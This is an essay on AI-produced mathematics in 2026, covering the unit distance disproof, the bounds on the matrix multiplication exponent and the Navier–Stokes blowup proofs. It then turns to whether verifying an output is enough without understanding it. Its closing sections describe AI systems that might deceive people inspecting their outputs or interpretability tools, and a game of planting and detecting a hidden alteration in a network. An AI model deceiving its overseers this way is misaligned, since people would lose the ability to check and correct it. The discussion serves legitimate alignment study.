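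None of the experiments shows reinforcement learning producing an elementary step the model lacked. In the artificial language this was impossible by design, because every valid move follows from the rules in the original training data. The Countdown result suggests that missing steps are a serious obstacle, as one would expect if a model must sometimes succeed in order to learn.

The new reasoning in these experiments consisted of new combinations of known steps. That may be less limiting than it sounds, because a proof in Lean is also a chain of permitted steps. But the combinations were short, usually between two and six operations. The experiments do not show how well training works when a model must find a useful chain of hundreds of steps, which is a much harder search.

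### From small models to frontier training

Wen and colleagues note that most studies of this kind use models with at most 32 billion parameters, because larger experiments cost too much. The training runs are also short. Yue and colleagues followed their model for 450 training steps and Wang and colleagues trained theirs for 100, while R1-Zero was trained for 10,400.

Longer training could change the results in either direction. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as training continued, so more training might further narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In the grammar experiment, however, merged steps began to spread only after thousands of iterations, so a short study would have missed them. Larger base models also give reinforcement learning more facts and techniques to combine.

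The mathematics of repeated attempts and multiplied step probabilities applies to models of any size, but the percentages measured on small models do not carry over to larger ones. Neither does the finding that base models overtake trained ones, which already varied among small models with the benchmark and the training method. Outside researchers cannot repeat the test on the strongest commercial systems because the companies do not release the base models.

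## How new the ideas in machine-found mathematics are

The small models in the string and grammar experiments learned new combinations of steps they already knew. In 2026 much larger models solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and experts could compare the proofs with the literature. The most thorough comparison concerns a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

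### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. A row of points spaced 1 unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a circle of radius √65 around a grid point passes through 16 other grid points. Dividing all lengths by √65 turns these distances into 1, and a large grid then has almost 8n unit pairs. A circle with squared radius 65 × 17 = 1,105 passes through 32 grid points, and one with squared radius 1,105 × 29 passes through 64. Each doubling requires another prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. These primes keep getting larger, so each doubling needs a bigger increase in the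 size of the grid than the one before. The resulting number of unit pairs is n^(1 + C/log log n) for a constant C, and the exponent approaches 1 as n grows.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. He expected every large enough set of n points to have fewer than n^1.001 unit pairs, and likewise for any other exponent above 1. The best proven upper limit, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets with at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs.

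### A lattice of growing dimension

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a shorter version. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, start from the fact that Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. They replace these with numbers from larger number fields. A number field extends the fractions by adding the roots of a polynomial, and its degree is the number of fractions it takes to specify one element. The construction has five steps:

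1. Find many numbers of absolute value 1, because adding such a number to a point moves it a distance of exactly 1. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. In a suitable field of degree 2f, the prime 101 splits into f such pairs of factors. Each pair offers k + 1 choices of how often to use one factor and how often its partner, which makes (k + 1)^f combinations.
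2. Keep the combinations that lead to actual numbers. In larger fields the factors are ideals, which multiply like numbers but need not correspond to any single number. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, h, and two ideals in the same class differ only by multiplication by a number. By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains at least (k + 1)^f / h of the combinations. Comparing these with one another gives that many numbers, and dividing each by its complex conjugate gives a number of absolute value 1.
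3. Turn the field into a lattice. Each element corresponds to a complex number in f essentially different ways, much as √2 can stand for either root of x² = 2. Listing all f versions makes the element a point in a space of 2f dimensions, and the elements with a given common denominator form a regular grid there. In the fields that Alon and colleagues use, a number with absolute value 1 in one version has it in every version, so each number from step 2 is a short step in the lattice.
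4. Keep only the lattice points whose coordinates all have size at most R. From any point that is not too close to the edge, every short step leads to another point in this region.
5. Project the region to the plane by keeping one complex coordinate of each point. Different lattice points land in different places, and points that were one short step apart land exactly distance 1 apart.

Suppose, for illustration, that raising f by 1 multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of short steps from each point by 2. A region with n = 1,000^f points then has 2^f short steps from each point. Since 2^f is about n^0.1, there are roughly n^1.1 unit pairs, and the exponent stays at 1.1 as f grows. In Erdős's grid, the exponent falls because each doubling of the number of steps requires multiplying the number of points by a larger factor than the last.

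The argument needs infinitely many fields of growing degree in which 101 keeps splitting completely while h and the spacing of the lattice stay under control. Infinite class field towers, which Golod and Shafarevich discovered in the 1960s, supply them. In Alon and colleagues' worked example, k is about 7.6 × 10¹⁷, which makes the lattice extremely fine, and the exponent is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) sharpened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014.

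### Which parts were new

Most of the ingredients had already been published. Lenstra had used infinite class field towers to build error-correcting codes, and other mathematicians had used them for sphere packing. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had constructed towers in which infinitely many primes split. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument, but they needed it to produce only one number.

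Alon and colleagues single out one idea as new, which is to let the degree of the field grow without limit. High-dimensional lattices are a natural thing to try for codes and sphere packings, which are high-dimensional problems, but the unit distance problem is two-dimensional. Sawin explains why the obvious generalisation does not lead to this idea. Taking ever larger regions of any single field gives Erdős's bound again, and that calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of fields.

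The model's own proof was more complicated than necessary. It used each prime factor only once, so it needed many different primes to split at the same time, which required a careful estimate of how many a tower can accommodate. After reading the proof, Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough if it is used many times. The model also built its towers from cubic fields, and Victor Wang suggested simpler ones based on quadratic fields. The extra complexity suggests that the model did not simply look up the strongest theorem available, since the towers of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna would have made the careful estimate unnecessary.

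### Nine opinions on novelty

All nine authors contributed a personal reflection, and several call the result a major achievement. Timothy Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. The authors disagree about how original it is.

Arul Shankar gives the model the most credit. He thinks the proof shows that AI can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out, though he also finds it very human. He writes that fixing the primes and varying the field is familiar in parts of number theory, but that using a tower of growing degree is much less common. Wang puts more weight on precedent, pointing out that sequences of growing degree have settled many problems over finite fields and that mathematicians had used them in combinatorics before.

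Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, was slightly less surprised by the result once he learned that it was a counterexample, and less surprised still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own grid. He calls that generalisation natural in hindsight but highly non-trivial, and regrets that it brings no powerful new geometric tools. Noga Alon is more enthusiastic. He finds the use of number theory elegant and clever, and points out that many excellent researchers had tried the problem and failed. Their failure is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems because, as Bloom notes, most of them were probably trying to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it.

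Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for one using fields of bounded degree, without success. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but he found the idea intimidating and knew that it often fails. He warns against calling a proof obvious once it is finished. The two views are compatible because Wood's imagined team would have known to look for a counterexample and would have included the right specialists, two advantages that people working on the problem had mostly lacked.

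Gowers proposes a way to measure this. Suppose an expert needs k bits of hints, each equivalent to one yes-or-no answer, and then time t to finish the proof. Someone without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t. Ten bits give 1,024 possibilities, which a patient searcher can work through, but 40 bits give about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, "look for a counterexample" is nominally one bit, though it was worth more because almost everyone believed the conjecture. The next hint would point towards generalising the grid. Sawin suggested a third, to use fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short. He thinks it would be much longer for Guth and Katz's proof about the number of different distances among n points, which used several surprising ideas. He admits that this is speculation.

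Daniel Litt compares the result to a few other well-known problems that were solved by short, clever arguments. He suspects that such problems stay unsolved because specialists settle on a wrong belief or don't know the relevant field. If so, the result reflects how mathematicians divide up their work as much as it reflects the model's ability.

### Matrix multiplication from Strassen to AlphaEvolve

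Fast matrix multiplication has a longer record of people and machines working on the same question. The textbook way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he had set out to prove that fewer than eight was impossible.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices. Doubling the size multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. For n × n matrices, the work grows as n^2.81. Researchers write ω for the smallest exponent that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries.

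A proposed scheme is an algebraic identity, which software can check exactly, so the problem suits automated search. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the problem as a single-player game and learned by reinforcement learning, much as AlphaZero had learned chess. Using Strassen's scheme twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices in 49 steps. AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 steps, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found one with 48 steps that works without this restriction. *Strassen, minus one* describes how a language model proposed changes to code and an automatic checker kept only the schemes that computed the right product.

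These schemes are new, but they barely affect what is known about ω. A scheme with 48 multiplications, used recursively, gives an exponent of about 2.79, and human theorists had reached 2.38 decades earlier by more abstract methods. Theorists were still lowering the exponent in 2023, when Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou presented a numerically small improvement. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that the computer scientist François Le Gall thought it came from an unexpected new technique. By 2025 the record was 2.371339.

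### The exponent 9/4

In August 2026, Google DeepMind lowered the bound to 2.37117. Within about two months, OpenAI lowered it to 2.258 and then to 9/4, or 2.25.

OpenAI's proof uses the fact that polynomials can be multiplied with fewer multiplications of coefficients than the usual method takes. Three multiplications, ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), are enough to find the product of a + bx and c + dx, instead of the usual four, because subtracting the first two from the third gives the middle coefficient. For polynomials with r and s coefficients, r + s − 1 multiplications replace rs. The proof extracts matrix products from these polynomial products. Multiplying by one long polynomial can replace two separate, smaller multiplications, one using its lowest-order coefficients and the other its highest. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain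 how OpenAI's proof fits a third smaller multiplication into the same product.

The framework around this step is old. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) trace parts of it to Schönhage (1981), Strassen (1986, 1988), and Coppersmith and Winograd (1990). They identify a central ingredient of OpenAI's proof as a way to separate products that share a common factor. Amanov and colleagues also say that the proof uses new ideas, and they prove that no combination of its ingredients can give a bound below 9/4.

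Mathematicians used the ideas almost immediately. OpenAI had proved that faster algorithms exist but had not constructed any. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), Rafael Pass generalised the three-for-one step and constructed such algorithms explicitly. Amanov and colleagues showed that an n² × n matrix and an n × n² matrix can be multiplied almost as fast as one can write down the n⁴ entries of their product.

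On 24 November OpenAI published a proof, with the exponent formalised in Lean, that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the work must exceed n² by a constant factor, such as 2.5. Maier (2026) summarises the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If an algorithm did better, it could be used repeatedly to shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem limits how small such networks can get, so the algorithm cannot exist.

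Many researchers had expected ω to be 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of it, although he saw no strong argument either way. The existence of a proof shocked him more than the value did, because he had never expected a lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Bill Gasarch, another complexity theorist, had thought 9/4 might be the right answer. He writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

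In May, Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, because he could imagine a machine finding one by trying many things, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. The lower bound for ω, by contrast, is a proof that something is impossible, using an approach that leading experts did not foresee. Among these results, it is the best candidate for an idea that would have needed a long list of hints. However, specialists have had only days to study the 111 pages and may yet find that the main steps resemble known arguments.

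### Navier–Stokes and the disputed method

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as air and water. One of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Proving any one of four official statements solves the problem. Statements A and B are that flows with no outside force stay smooth, while C and D are that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

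On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D. In the proof's solution, a fluid that starts at rest develops a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit while the fluid's total energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the group of agents that produced the proof exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours.

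Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced blowup under a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They had used models from several companies, including OpenAI's Codex, and built on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy, which the mathematician Terence Tao explains in a post (Tao (2026)), is to repeatedly add small, localised ripples to a flow. The existing flow amplifies each ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then the next one is added. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed a force that was not fully smooth, and Alpöge and Buckmaster made it smooth.

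According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about this progress and adopted the same method. He argues mainly that the route through a smooth force was unusual. He said in Live Science that almost nobody else he knew of was working on it.

OpenAI agrees that it started the project because of a rumour, which it says it heard on 1 September, that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It then set its agents to work on all the open ones. By its account, neither its researchers nor the agents saw the pair's work before publication. It also says it gave all four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents, so nobody had to know in advance that C and D were the promising ones. Its agents also solved the Euler problem with no external force, a different result from the pair's. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, says the Euler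 proof used totally different means, but he accepts that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's.

The company has been less consistent about training data. In its announcement, it said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models. But in a statement quoted by Smithsonian magazine, it said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way.

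Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their methods, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so the similarity of the methods does not settle whether the allegation is true. Both teams relied heavily on that published work, according to Quanta Magazine. Testing the allegation would require OpenAI's training data and the agents' logs, which outsiders do not have. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour was a useful hint in Gowers's sense, since it suggested that at least some of these famous problems were within reach.

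The dispute has less bearing on whether the machine's ideas were new, because the underlying strategy came from two human mathematicians whichever account is right. The agents extended that strategy to a viscous fluid, which was hard because the terms in the equations must grow without limit and still cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also published a human-readable proof for the Euler equations. Tao describes both proofs as heavily AI-assisted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

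### Attribution

When human authors don't cite a closely related paper, readers usually assume that they didn't know about it and had the idea themselves. Wood points out that readers can't assume this of a model that is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work. OpenAI's unit distance paper did not properly cite several related results. Wang thinks the model's reasoning trace probably shows that it drew on work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. He also asks whether mathematicians who put papers online intend companies to use them for headline results.

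Missing citations are unfair to the people whose work was used, and they make novelty hard to judge. A proof can look original because the model produced a new idea or because the experts reading it do not know the source. A literature search can show that an idea is old, but it can't quite prove that an idea is new, because it may miss an earlier source.

Credit is also hard to assign among living researchers. Sawin attributes the unit distance result to a team at OpenAI in which Lijie Chen used the model and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its proof. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind his own results and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished work. Researchers who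 decide they cannot will have a reason to keep early ideas away from systems that might help develop them.

### How much verifiers contributed

Developers have disclosed little about how they trained the recent models, so it is unclear whether these results came from training against a verifier.

| Result | Role of an automatic check | What the developer says about the system |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications | Supplied the training reward | Reinforcement learning on this one task |
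| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | Selected among candidate programs | A language model proposed the changes |
| Unit distance disproof | None reported; mathematicians checked it | A general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics |
| Navier–Stokes blowup | Lean verification after the agents had a proof | A new model, in training since 28 August, run as thousands of agents |

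AlphaTensor is the clearest case of learning from a verifier, but its discoveries had little effect on the theory of matrix multiplication. The connection between this kind of learning and the results on famous problems is indirect. OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, so similar training probably helped its newer models with these problems. But OpenAI did not say in its announcements what rewards the newer models received, or how much worse the models would have done without those rewards.

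The mathematicians offer other explanations. Bloom mentions patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Tsimerman thinks a model can keep working through difficulties that would leave a person feeling overwhelmed. Litt notes that companies run their models on entire lists of problems and solve some of them, and Wood adds that the public does not see the failures. OpenAI, for example, found the unit distance proof while testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems.

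Wide reading comes mostly from the base model's training text, and running thousands of agents is a matter of compute. Patience is harder to classify. A model's persistence with an unlikely construction could be a learned habit, like R1-Zero's longer traces. Shankar read the trace for the unit distance problem and found that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample. It tried many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Giving the base model the same problem and the same compute could help show whether reinforcement learning taught the model to search this way, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

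### Would human proofs pass the same test?

Critics who say that AI only recombines existing ideas can point to most of these cases, and also to an OpenAI proof in quantum information. The computer scientist Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his own paper left off and overcomes that paper's limitations with techniques that specialists in other fields probably know collectively.

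Celebrated human proofs also build on existing work. Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture, one of Litt's examples, combines a reduction that other researchers had published in 1992, a nineteenth-century theorem about matrices and a cleverly chosen matrix. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture with Ricci flow, a tool Richard Hamilton had introduced two decades earlier. Even Guth and Katz, whose ideas Gowers considers much more surprising than those in the unit distance proof, used a topological theorem from 1942 to divide up space. None of these proofs would count as new if all of a proof's ingredients had to be new.

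It is more useful to judge a result by how hard the combination was to find and what else people can do with it. By that standard, the results differ widely. The unit distance proof combined known tools in a way that experts had missed, but Sawin sees serious obstacles to using it for the number of distinct distances or for unit distances in three dimensions. The upper bound on ω did better, since other mathematicians generalised its central step within weeks. Mathematicians have solved many other problems with Guth and Katz's methods, but it is too early to know whether the 9/4 lower bound will be as useful.

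## Whether a result that has been checked must also be understood

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 articles containing new results from across mathematics. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each. Many came with Lean scripts, so a computer could confirm the proofs long before mathematicians had read them, as Benjamin Friedman describes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). People have disagreed since at least the 1970s about whether such confirmation is enough.

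### The case that a check is enough

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that people could follow. It was wrong, but mathematicians accepted it for over a decade (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem in 1976, after an earlier proof that people could follow had failed. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to a finite number of cases and had a computer go through them, which took more than 1,000 hours, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. The proof was correct, although people could not follow it and, as Appel and Haken acknowledged, could not check it without a computer.

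The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians can go through a traditional proof and see for themselves that it works. Belief in the four-colour theorem depends partly on evidence that a machine ran correctly, which makes it more like belief in the result of an experiment. One reply was that traditional mathematics depends on similar evidence, because anyone who relies on a long calculation is relying on evidence that nobody made a mistake. If that is right, the practical question is whether people or computers make fewer mistakes, and for thousands of routine cases it is surely computers.

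There is also a philosophical argument for trusting the check. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) describes and opposes what philosophers call the Standard View. In Jeremy Avigad's version, a statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a formal derivation, and judging an ordinary proof correct in effect means judging that such a derivation exists. On this view, a journal article gives readers good reason to believe in a formal proof that nobody has written out, whereas a Lean file contains one.

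Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), holds a similar view about research in general. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field of research and development. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks people could not check an advanced AI's most important work. Christiano gives little argument for the claim, but examples are easy to find. Someone who could never design a processor can run programs on one and time them, and physicists who would not have thought of general relativity can test its predictions.

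Machines can also make checking easier. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program. But if a second model flags a suspected bug, a person can much more easily tell whether it is real.

### Understanding as the purpose of proof

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, thought people argued over the proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubt had little to do with it. Secco and Pereira offer some support for this in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, where they report that some of the first critics objected to the proof's apparent lack of structure and elegance.

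Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, argues that mathematicians succeed when they enable people to think more clearly about mathematics, and that this can't be measured by counting theorems. His best evidence comes from his own early career, when he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He says plenty of good questions remained. He blames his papers, which were hard to read and assumed background that few people shared, and a system that gives credit mainly for new theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put his effort into explaining how he thought, and sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

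This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that a mathematician can prove theorems faster than others in the field can absorb them, and that people may then leave the field. AI companies can now produce theorems much faster than Thurston did.

Programmers use "technical debt" for the extra work that hasty code creates later. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the MIT mathematician Henry Cohn says that current models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions. Their proofs may contain new and important ideas, but these are often buried in elaborate calculations and needless complications. Somebody then has to extract the ideas, which is slow, unpleasant work that earns mathematicians less credit than the original discovery.

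Cohn compares two proofs by human mathematicians. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, has had little influence. Even if it is valid, other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it. By contrast, Maryna Viazovska solved a problem that Cohn had worked on unsuccessfully for years, and her solution opened up new work for him and others.

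He goes further, saying that understanding and usefulness are inseparable because people who lack understanding usually ask the wrong question. That is too strong for individual results, since AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices gives the right answer even to a user who doesn't know why it works. The claim is more convincing for a whole field. Other mathematicians could build on OpenAI's 9/4 upper bound so quickly only because they understood its central step. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which a machine produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made the real proof important.

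Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do its job in mathematics. Kempe's proof illustrates why correctness may not be necessary. It was wrong, but it contained key ideas that Appel and Haken later used in their proof.

In 1999, Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement was true. He thought it would end mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while they search for proofs. Unlike the oracle, the AI systems of 2026 supply proofs as well as verdicts. Sawin could simplify the unit distance proof only because he had the model's argument to read.

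Some mathematicians do not share Thurston's priorities. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted his essay, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that someone with his extraordinary mathematical ability should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Informal explanation might satisfy Thurston but leave others with nothing they can rely on. *As Thurston Says* contrasts his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers, and warns against taking isolated quotations to describe the whole discipline.

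### Value and justification

Someone who thinks a check is enough could agree with nearly all of this, because an opaque proof can be poor mathematics and still leave no reasonable doubt that the theorem is true. Critics need a separate argument about justification to show that a check is not enough for belief.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, written after AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) say that proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs. A proof gives readers a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. In practice mathematicians often trust one another's work, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know that they are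 true until he has studied them.

This is a real difference, but the person who relies on Lean still has good reasons to believe the theorem. A number theorist who cites a theorem from geometry without reading its proof is also relying on authority, that of the author and a few referees. Mathematicians have always done this, and a proof checker is less likely than a referee to miss a faulty step. The argument does establish that two people can be equally sure of a theorem when only one of them could explain why it is true or defend it against an objection.

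Thurston also wrote that mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about ideas, and that people are poor at checking proofs formally but good at sensing weaknesses in them. That was a fair description in 1994, when he called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". They are now within reach for many new results, and Kempe's error shows that a whole community can miss a flaw for years. Critical readers are still needed to judge whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

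Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that people cannot govern a world in which machines do most of the thinking if everyone defers blindly to the output. He therefore wants mathematically trained people spread throughout industry and government. His argument requires only that enough people remain able to understand the proofs, even if no one understands all of them.

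### Outputs that people cannot check

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky considers an AI system that acts in the world and knows more than people do in the field where it is working. It will consider options that they would not think of, and its plans may depend on facts that they do not know, so they cannot work out everything a plan will do. Yudkowsky concludes that people could foresee all the effects only if the system were much weaker than they are in that field. A system that understands its situation might also choose outputs that deceive the people inspecting them.

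He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could build one and feel the cold air, but they could not tell why it was cold, because the machine relies on physics they had not discovered. They would probably miss a danger they had no reason to look for, such as a coolant that is poisonous if it leaks. People can therefore test for an effect they want without understanding the mechanism, but they may not know what else to test for.

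Testing also requires that people survive a failure. Yudkowsky thinks the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful system would be fatal. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he expects them to learn a lot beforehand from experiments on weaker systems. He is confident in checking even though he thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will permanently disempower humanity.

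In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to how easy checking is. If it were generally easy, people could hand difficult research to AI and keep only the good work. In 2022 Wentworth offered a counterexample from computer science. A program that eventually stops can be written in one line, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops. Wentworth thinks people get the impression that checking is generally easy from problems such as equations and passwords, where solutions are easy to check by design. Wei's evidence for the verifier's law, described earlier, has the same bias toward problems that are easy to check.

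However, someone who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, even if it would, and ask for another. Proof assistants such as Lean work this way, since they require whoever asserts a statement to prove it.

This policy is much weaker when the flaw is hard to find, especially if someone hid it deliberately. A security hole can take months to find, but anyone who finds it can prove it exists by breaking in. Many other disputes have no such test. Jurors hear each lawyer point out the flaws in the other's case and still sometimes convict innocent people. Leike's method of having one model criticise another's work should therefore work best where the person can test the criticism directly.

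Checking work can also be much easier than producing it and still be too slow. If checking takes 1% of the effort, people would need 100 years of expert time to check work that would have taken them 10,000 years to produce. A commenter in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* similarly says that people might understand an advanced technology in principle, but only after months or years of study.

### Auditing a result and auditing a system

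People who want to rely on a theorem can check its proof and ignore the system that produced it. Once a sound checker has accepted the proof, it doesn't matter whether that system is wrong 99 times in 100 or has never been wrong.

Checking a finished game of Go against the rules shows whether a program won, but does not guarantee that its next move will be good. KataGo had won almost all its games when an adversary found positions in which it blundered. The same limit applies to an agent that sends emails or runs a power station, so people have to audit the system before they can rely on what it will do next.

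A record of success is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure, so such a record cannot firmly rule out that rate. At that rate, the agent would probably fail at least once in the next 1,000 tasks. The calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, and an attacker will look for tasks that do not.

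Some actions can carry certificates too. Engineers could require a program that controls a lift to prove that each command keeps the doors shut while the lift is moving, because they can state that condition exactly. Nobody knows how to write such a condition for a good hiring decision or an honest email. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicitly written software on many tasks, which leaves risks that verification does not remove. He also doubts that people can avoid the problem by building tools instead of agents. A user can turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, having it answer in commands for a robot, and running it in a loop.

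*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which Evan Hubinger based on conversations with Olah, describes a plan for auditing a system by looking inside it. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks. Before using a system, developers would inspect what it had learned and discard it if they found something dangerous. Olah's team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle. Another researcher has to identify the change from the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. Hubinger notes that such an inspection might fail if the system were actively trying to deceive the tools.

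### What the disagreement depends on

Whether people need more than a check depends mainly on whether the check covers what they want, whether they can learn the method later, and whether they can read the system's own reasoning.

A check on a theorem covers nearly everything if the formal statement is right, but a check on a plan may cover only the effects that somebody thought to measure. Christiano and Yudkowsky are closer on this than their exchange suggests. Christiano doubts that he would want an arbitrarily capable AI to pursue any physically implemented reward as hard as it could. He is more hopeful about a reward that becomes more sophisticated as the system does.

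If people can learn the method later, a checked proof only means that understanding comes after certainty. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) discusses two mathematicians' responses to the prospect of machine proofs. Levent Doğan asks why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind would welcome useful truths that machines confirm, even if people never understand them. The essay proposes that mathematicians accept a result only once it has been explained. That would protect understanding, but people would have to set aside results they had every reason to think true, possibly for years.

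Whether people will be able to read a system's reasoning is the least certain. Hubinger reports Olah's conjecture that as models improve, they become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. On this view, very simple models are easy to read, somewhat larger ones use confused concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones, and stronger ones use clearer concepts that people recognise. Beyond about human level, Olah expects the concepts to stay clear but become alien, and so harder for people to interpret. His evidence for the middle stage, where models become easier to interpret, was that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. The last stage was a guess about systems that did not exist in 2019.

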